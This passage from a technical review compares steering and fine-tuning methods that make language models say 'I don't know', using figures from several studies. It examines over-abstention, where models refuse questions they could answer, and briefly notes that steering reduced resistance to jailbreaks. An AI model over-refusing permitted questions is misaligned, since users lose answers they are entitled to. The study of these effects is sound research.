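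Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested gating on ordinary factual questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B 4,000 questions from PopQA, which covers entities of varying popularity, and allowed the models to reply "I don't know". To sort errors by consistency, they collected each model's top-choice answer and five random samples. An error was "uncertain" if at most two samples repeated it and "confident" if at least four did, provided that none of the six answers was right.

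Steering every question toward "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors. The vector seems to mostly affect questions on which the model was already close to abstaining, as a threshold shift would. It leaves in place the errors that a user is least likely to notice by asking again.

Gating can't make a steered model refuse more confident errors, because at a given strength a gate can only remove refusals that ungated steering would have caused. When the probe flags a confident error, gated steering usually won't make the model refuse, whereas a system that withholds flagged answers will always withhold it.

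Sadeghi and Becker decided which questions to steer using a probe read before the model began its answer. Their target, set in advance, was for gating to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and cause at most half as much over-abstention as ungated steering on questions the model had answered correctly. Gating reduced over-abstention on those questions, but only Qwen met the target.

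The target isn't very demanding. If the probe's flags are unrelated to which questions the vector can make the model refuse, meeting it requires flagging 80% of uncertain errors and no more than 50% of correctly answered questions, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.84, or an AUC of roughly 0.72. Two of the three gates missed these rates at the threshold the researchers used, which suggests that ordinary factual errors are much harder to flag than invented entities, which probes separate from real ones almost perfectly.

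Gates may also become less reliable when the questions change. For example, a gate built on Lavi and colleagues' logistic-regression probe would miss many more unanswerable questions on new datasets. Goyal and Daumé found a related weakness when they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The steered models still refused harmful requests on ordinary tests, but with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, they complied much more often than before steering. This happened even with methods explicitly designed to preserve correct refusals.

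## How does steering compare with fine-tuning a model to abstain?

Fine-tuning has a clear advantage over a fixed steering vector, which pushes the model the same way on every question. Training can adjust the weights so that the model treats questions whose answers it knows differently from those whose answers it doesn't. But training can also change the model's answers, so a fine-tuned model may outperform a steered one without being any better at choosing which questions to decline.

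### Training a model to decline

In the fine-tuning methods of 2023 and 2024, developers first ask the model a set of training questions and check which ones it gets wrong. In "I don't know" fine-tuning, they replace the target answer to each of those questions with an admission of ignorance, then train the model on the result. R-Tuning keeps an answer in the target and adds a statement of certainty. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, every training example contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. At test time, Zhang and colleagues count "unsure" as an abstention.

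These labels describe the model as it was before training. If training changes what the model knows, some labels become wrong, and developers who update the model have to collect the labels again. R-Tuning also teaches the model to state facts it has just got wrong, which may be one reason for its weak results below.

TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues published in 2026, uses reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts each question several times. Correct answers score +1, abstentions 0 and errors −1, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. This requires a judge that can check answers, but no labels for what the model knows. The average reward equals accuracy minus hallucination rate, so TruthRL trains directly on that composite score.

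The reward for abstaining should control how cautious the model becomes. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average. If an abstention earns $r_{\text{abs}}$, the model does better by answering when

$$2p - 1 > r_{\text{abs}}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{1 + r_{\text{abs}}}{2}$$

The threshold is 50% at the default reward of 0, 25% at −0.5 and 75% at +0.5. Training with these three rewards should therefore produce models with very different coverage.

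In practice, raising TruthRL's reward for abstaining doesn't reliably make a model abstain more. Zhang and colleagues used TruthRL to train three models at all three rewards, with three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage (the share of questions answered) varied by less than five percentage points across the rewards. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% at a reward of −0.5 to 46% at +0.5, although the higher reward should have made the model abstain more.

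The experiments with Qwen2.5-7B also included lower rewards for abstaining. At −1, where an abstention is penalized as much as an error, the model answered nearly every question. At −0.9, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being correct is above 5%, so the model should still have answered most questions. Instead, coverage dropped sharply, then changed little as the reward rose further. UCPO, another method from 2026, is designed to prevent this drop by recalculating the value of an abstention during training.

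Steering is easier to adjust than fine-tuning, because developers can change the steering strength $\alpha$ without retraining the model. But a confidence threshold on an ordinary model offers the same control and doesn't alter the answers.

### Training a steering solution into the weights

CASAL (2025) combines the two approaches: it uses steering to produce training targets, then trains the model to reach them unaided. Its researchers sort questions into known and unknown by repeated sampling, and average the residual-stream activations $a(x)$ of each group at one layer, giving $\bar a_K$ and $\bar a_U$. Every training question then gets a target activation:

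$$t(x) = \begin{cases} a(x) + \alpha\,(\bar a_U - \bar a_K) & \text{if the question is unknown} \\ a(x) + \alpha\,(\bar a_K - \bar a_U) & \text{if the question is known} \end{cases}$$

They train a small network, initialised as a copy of part of that layer, to minimise the squared distance between its output and these targets. Then they put its weights back into the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they use layer 16 and $\alpha = 4$. They never train on refusal text, and they add no vector once the model is in use.

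CASAL's targets push known and unknown questions in opposite directions, which ordinary steering can't do. In the earlier made-up example, adding a fixed vector left projections of 2 and 6 still 4 apart. If 2 and 6 were the average projections for known and unknown questions, CASAL's targets at $\alpha = 4$ would be −14 and 22, which are 36 apart.

CASAL uses the known and unknown labels only during training. Afterwards, the new weights steer the model toward answering or abstaining based on the question's activations, so CASAL resembles gated steering with the gate built into the layer. If a known question is misclassified as unknown, the model may decline a question it could have answered.

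*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* gives the share of unknown questions that the model attempts and the share of known questions that it refuses, which is enough to calculate $d'$:

| Test questions | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from the web | 49% → 68% | 8% → 12% | 1.4 → 1.6 |
| PopQA, a held-out group | 26% → 77% | 18% → 19% | 0.3 → 1.6 |
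| WorldCuisines, about photos of food | 28% → 67% | 14% → 25% | 0.5 → 1.1 |

On PopQA, the unedited model was barely more likely to decline unknown questions than known ones. The trained model declined 77% of unknown questions but only 19% of known ones. A pure threshold shift that reached the same 77% would have raised abstention on known questions to about 68%. The difference between 68% and 19% is strong evidence that training made abstention more sensitive to what the model knows. On TriviaQA, the gain in sensitivity is much smaller. On WorldCuisines, a model that reads images became more sensitive, but its over-abstention also rose considerably.

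These error rates are far above the under-8% rate in the paper's tests of different labelling thresholds, so the two experiments evidently used different data or settings.

The refusal counts also include some correct answers. On PopQA's known questions, the unedited model scored 91.1% for accuracy and 18.2% for refusals. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 9% of its replies must count as both correct and refused. The researchers counted refusals by searching each reply for phrases such as "difficult to" and "does not provide", which can easily appear in a reply that also gives the right answer. For WorldCuisines after training, the overlap is at least 16% of replies, so much of the apparent over-abstention there may be harmless hedging. A similar problem could affect the unknown questions. In one sample, the trained model wrote that it had found little information about the song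 "I Wanna Be A Hippy", then named a Belgian band.

The main baselines are two standard forms of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer one reply over another. Both baselines used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. On known questions, the results were:

| | Refused: PopQA | TriviaQA | EntityQA | Correct: PopQA | TriviaQA | EntityQA |
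|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.2% | 7.9% | 8.9% | 91.1% | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.3% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 82.9% | 92.5% | 85.8% |
| DPO | 21.8% | 14.4% | 17.7% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| CASAL | 19.9% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 89.9% |

CASAL refused the fewest known questions among the trained models, although its lead over supervised fine-tuning on PopQA is well within the error margins. Its accuracy on that dataset fell by six points, while refusals rose by less than two. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from right answers becoming wrong rather than from extra refusals.

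The paper shows the baselines' hallucination rates only in a graph, where CASAL trained on 640 examples matches or beats both baselines trained on 12,800. This supports the claim that CASAL needs much less data. However, $d'$ can't be calculated for the baselines from this graph, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from sensitivity and how much from the abstention threshold.

The DPO baseline may also be weaker than it should be. According to the published description, each preference pair has an answer as the preferred reply and a refusal as the rejected one. On unknown questions, that would teach the model *not* to abstain. The description may omit pairs in which the refusal is preferred, but checking this would require the code or data.

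Each CASAL training run took two to five minutes on a single GPU. The researchers estimate that CASAL uses about one-thirtieth as much compute per token as LoRA. This estimate covers only the last training stage, so it excludes sampling ten answers per question, which the baselines also require.

CASAL also reportedly cut hallucinations on EntityQA from 50.7% to 11.7% after training on TriviaQA alone. But the hallucination and accuracy figures given for EntityQA before training are identical to those for TriviaQA's web questions, and the accuracy figure conflicts with the EntityQA baseline in the table above. The 50.7% may be a copying error, in which case the size of the improvement is unknown.

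### CASAL against ordinary steering

*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* also compares the trained model with contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method that adds a difference-of-means vector at run time. The researchers tested both methods at many layers. Both reduced hallucinations by a similar amount, but steering hurt accuracy on known questions much more in the later layers. By layer 30, that accuracy had dropped from about 90% to about 10%. CASAL kept it at roughly 70–80% or higher when applied between layers 10 and 20.

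Layer 30 is close to the top of a 32-layer model, and a developer would be unlikely to choose it for steering after seeing that result. Comparing the methods at each one's best layer would be more useful, but the paper doesn't give numbers for this.

It's also unclear how steering loses the correct answers. The main text reports a significant rise in refusals at later layers, but the graph's caption gives low refusal rates of 10–15% for both methods. If the caption is right, the steered model mostly gave wrong or broken answers. That would be a different failure from over-abstention, and a better gate or a lower threshold would help only by steering fewer known questions.

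### Refusing a topic instead of an unknown fact

Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025) make a broader comparison in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*. They made models refuse harmless topics, such as rivers, and tested whether the models refused the right questions. A model that refuses to discuss rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general. This experiment tests topic control and not the recognition of missing knowledge, because the model may know a great deal about the Nile.

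The test set covers 394 topics from YAGO, a public database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and has 30 questions per topic, written with the help of GPT-4o. *Generalisation* is the share of questions about narrower topics that the model refuses, such as questions about the Nile when the topic to refuse is rivers. *Specificity* is the share of questions about sibling and parent topics, such as oceans and bodies of water, that it still answers.

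The steering was gated by a detector for the topic. For fine-tuning, the researchers combined 320 refusals with 1,600 ordinary replies to questions outside the topic. Averaging their results over four open-weight models gives:

| | Refusals on the topic | On narrower topics | On siblings and parents | $d'$, narrower against siblings and parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated steering | 87% | 61% | 14% | 1.4 |
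| Supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 31% | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 63% | 46% | 15% | 1.0 |

Vasisht and colleagues emphasise the gap between generalisation and specificity, which was 10 percentage points for supervised fine-tuning, 26 for steering and 47 for a simple prompt. They take the larger gaps as a sign that steering and prompting make the model over-refuse. However, a small gap doesn't show that a model refuses the right questions. A model that refused half of all questions at random would have 50% generalisation and 50% specificity, and therefore no gap.

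The refusal rates suggest the opposite. Compared with steering, fine-tuning made the models refuse more than twice as many of the questions they should have answered. It also made them refuse more questions on the narrower topics, and the two differences nearly cancel in $d'$. Fine-tuning and steering therefore seem to have separated the topics about equally well, with fine-tuning having a lower threshold for refusing. This comparison may slightly favor fine-tuning, since half of the questions used to train it to refuse were about narrower topics.

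The order reversed for combined topics, such as drinking alcohol in parks, where the gap was 10 points for steering and 43 for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models answered only 48% of the questions about sibling and parent topics. So the original ranking by gap is unreliable even within this study.

### Better abstentions or better answers?

Training can lower risk by turning a model's wrong answers into right ones or by making the model better at withholding wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues designed their comparison to separate these two effects.

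The split follows from counting errors. Suppose that a model answers all $N$ questions and gets a share $r_0$ wrong. An intervention then corrects some answers, breaks others and withholds some. The number of errors left is

$$\text{errors left} = r_0 N - (\text{corrected} - \text{broken}) - (\text{wrong answers withheld})$$

At coverage $C$, the model still answers $CN$ questions and withholds $(1-C)N$. Dividing the errors by $CN$ gives the formula introduced earlier, where $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net gain from changed answers and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is rejection precision:

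$$r(C) = \frac{r_0}{C} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-C}{C}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

For policy B in the earlier 1,000-question example, this gives a risk of 22.9%, the same as counting the errors directly.

The formula also shows how much risk falls when the model answers better. At 70% coverage, a 5-point gain in $G_{\text{ans}}$ lowers risk by 5 points, while rejection precision would have to rise by almost 12 points to have the same effect. At 90% coverage it would have to rise by 45 points, because the model withholds too few answers for rejection precision to affect risk much.

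Zhang and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They trained each model separately on each dataset, using 10,000 questions (5,000 for PopQA). Their baseline was the model before this training, with a confidence threshold, at matched coverage.

In the earlier comparison, TruthRL and semantic entropy on the original model had almost the same average rejection precision (84.3% and 84.6%). Semantic entropy was slightly ahead in six of the nine combinations. Based on the published numbers, random withholding would average about 55%, so both methods are much better than chance.

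TruthRL did improve the answers. $G_{\text{ans}}$ was positive in all nine combinations and averaged 5.1 points, measured as a share of the questions answered rather than of the whole test. TruthRL's average risk was 26.9%, against 31.3% for the semantic-entropy baseline. This 4.4-point difference is smaller than the answering gain because TruthRL's choices about what to withhold raised its risk by about 0.7 points.

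Those choices matter most when coverage is low. On PopQA, the TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B answered only 20% of the questions. Its rejection precision was one point below that of semantic entropy, but at this coverage the formula multiplies the difference by four. TruthRL's risk was therefore 31.5%, three points higher than that of the untrained model with a threshold, even though TruthRL's answers were slightly better.

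The split may be inaccurate for two reasons. First, $G_{\text{dis}}$ scores each abstention by the answer the original model would have given. If training taught the model the right answer to a question that it then declined, the abstention still counts as an avoided error. Second, the trained and untrained models used different prompts, and only TruthRL's mentioned that the model could say "I don't know". Some of the change in the answers could come from this wording rather than the training.

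### Training for accuracy, then withholding

If TruthRL's advantage comes from answering better, ordinary accuracy training should produce most of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method they call TAPS. They trained each model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so abstaining earned the same reward as a wrong answer. They then fitted a linear probe to predict whether each answer was correct, and withheld the answers that the probe scored lowest.

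Each row below compares average risk at the coverage of one abstention-trained model:

| Model trained to abstain | Its own risk | Untrained model with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (abstention reward 0) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

TAPS had 8.1 points less risk than R-Tuning and 9.4 less than UCPO. These margins are less impressive than they look, because a model not trained to abstain also beat both methods comfortably when given a good confidence threshold. UCPO did especially badly with Qwen3-8B on PopQA, where it withheld more than half of the original model's answers but the share of wrong answers only fell from about 78% to 72%.

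TruthRL is a stronger baseline. TAPS had 1.5 points less risk than TruthRL, averaged over TruthRL's three abstention rewards, and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built for long reasoning, where TAPS was 5.1 points better. On the other two models it was 0.3 points worse. These results suggest that a developer can match TruthRL without training a model to abstain, but they are weak evidence that TAPS is generally better.

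Accuracy training helped more consistently, improving accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination. It also lowered risk relative to the untrained model in 81 of 90 comparisons that used the same confidence measure for both.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by applying a probe to the answers that TruthRL still gives. With Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes did better than TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, so abstention training may still have some benefit. However, the probe can only withhold more answers, so it can't recover any that TruthRL has already declined to give.

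### Where would a steered model fall?

Zhang and colleagues didn't include a steering method in their comparison, so their results don't show whether steering would match TruthRL or a confidence threshold. The decomposition still applies to any steering experiment that tracks the same questions before and after the edit.

In Kazei's small steering experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, described earlier, the steered model declined 13 of 60 questions. It had originally got nine of those 13 wrong, so its rejection precision was 69%. Declining questions at random would have averaged 50%, but with only 13 abstentions, the 95% interval for the precision runs from about 42% to 87%.

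If the remaining answers had stayed the same, risk would have fallen from 50% to about 45%. But steering also changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. $G_{\text{ans}}$ was between −0.19 and −0.13, and risk rose to between 57% and 64%, even though the abstentions may have been reasonably well targeted.

TruthRL's answers improved by 5 points on average, so a comparison of overall risk would penalize this kind of steering both for the answers it makes wrong and for the answers that training corrects. A fine-tuned model may therefore beat a steered one for reasons unrelated to abstention. Researchers can check this by starting from the same model and reporting $G_{\text{ans}}$ and $G_{\text{dis}}$ separately at the same coverage.

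Researchers could also steer a model that has already had accuracy training, so that both methods start with equally good answers. But a steering direction found in the original model may not work in the trained one. Accuracy training often made Llama 3.1 8B's own confidence signals, including semantic entropy and the model's estimate that its answer is true, much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe remained fairly stable, but Zhang and colleagues had refitted it after training. For a fair test of steering, researchers would probably also need to find the direction and choose its strength again on the trained model.
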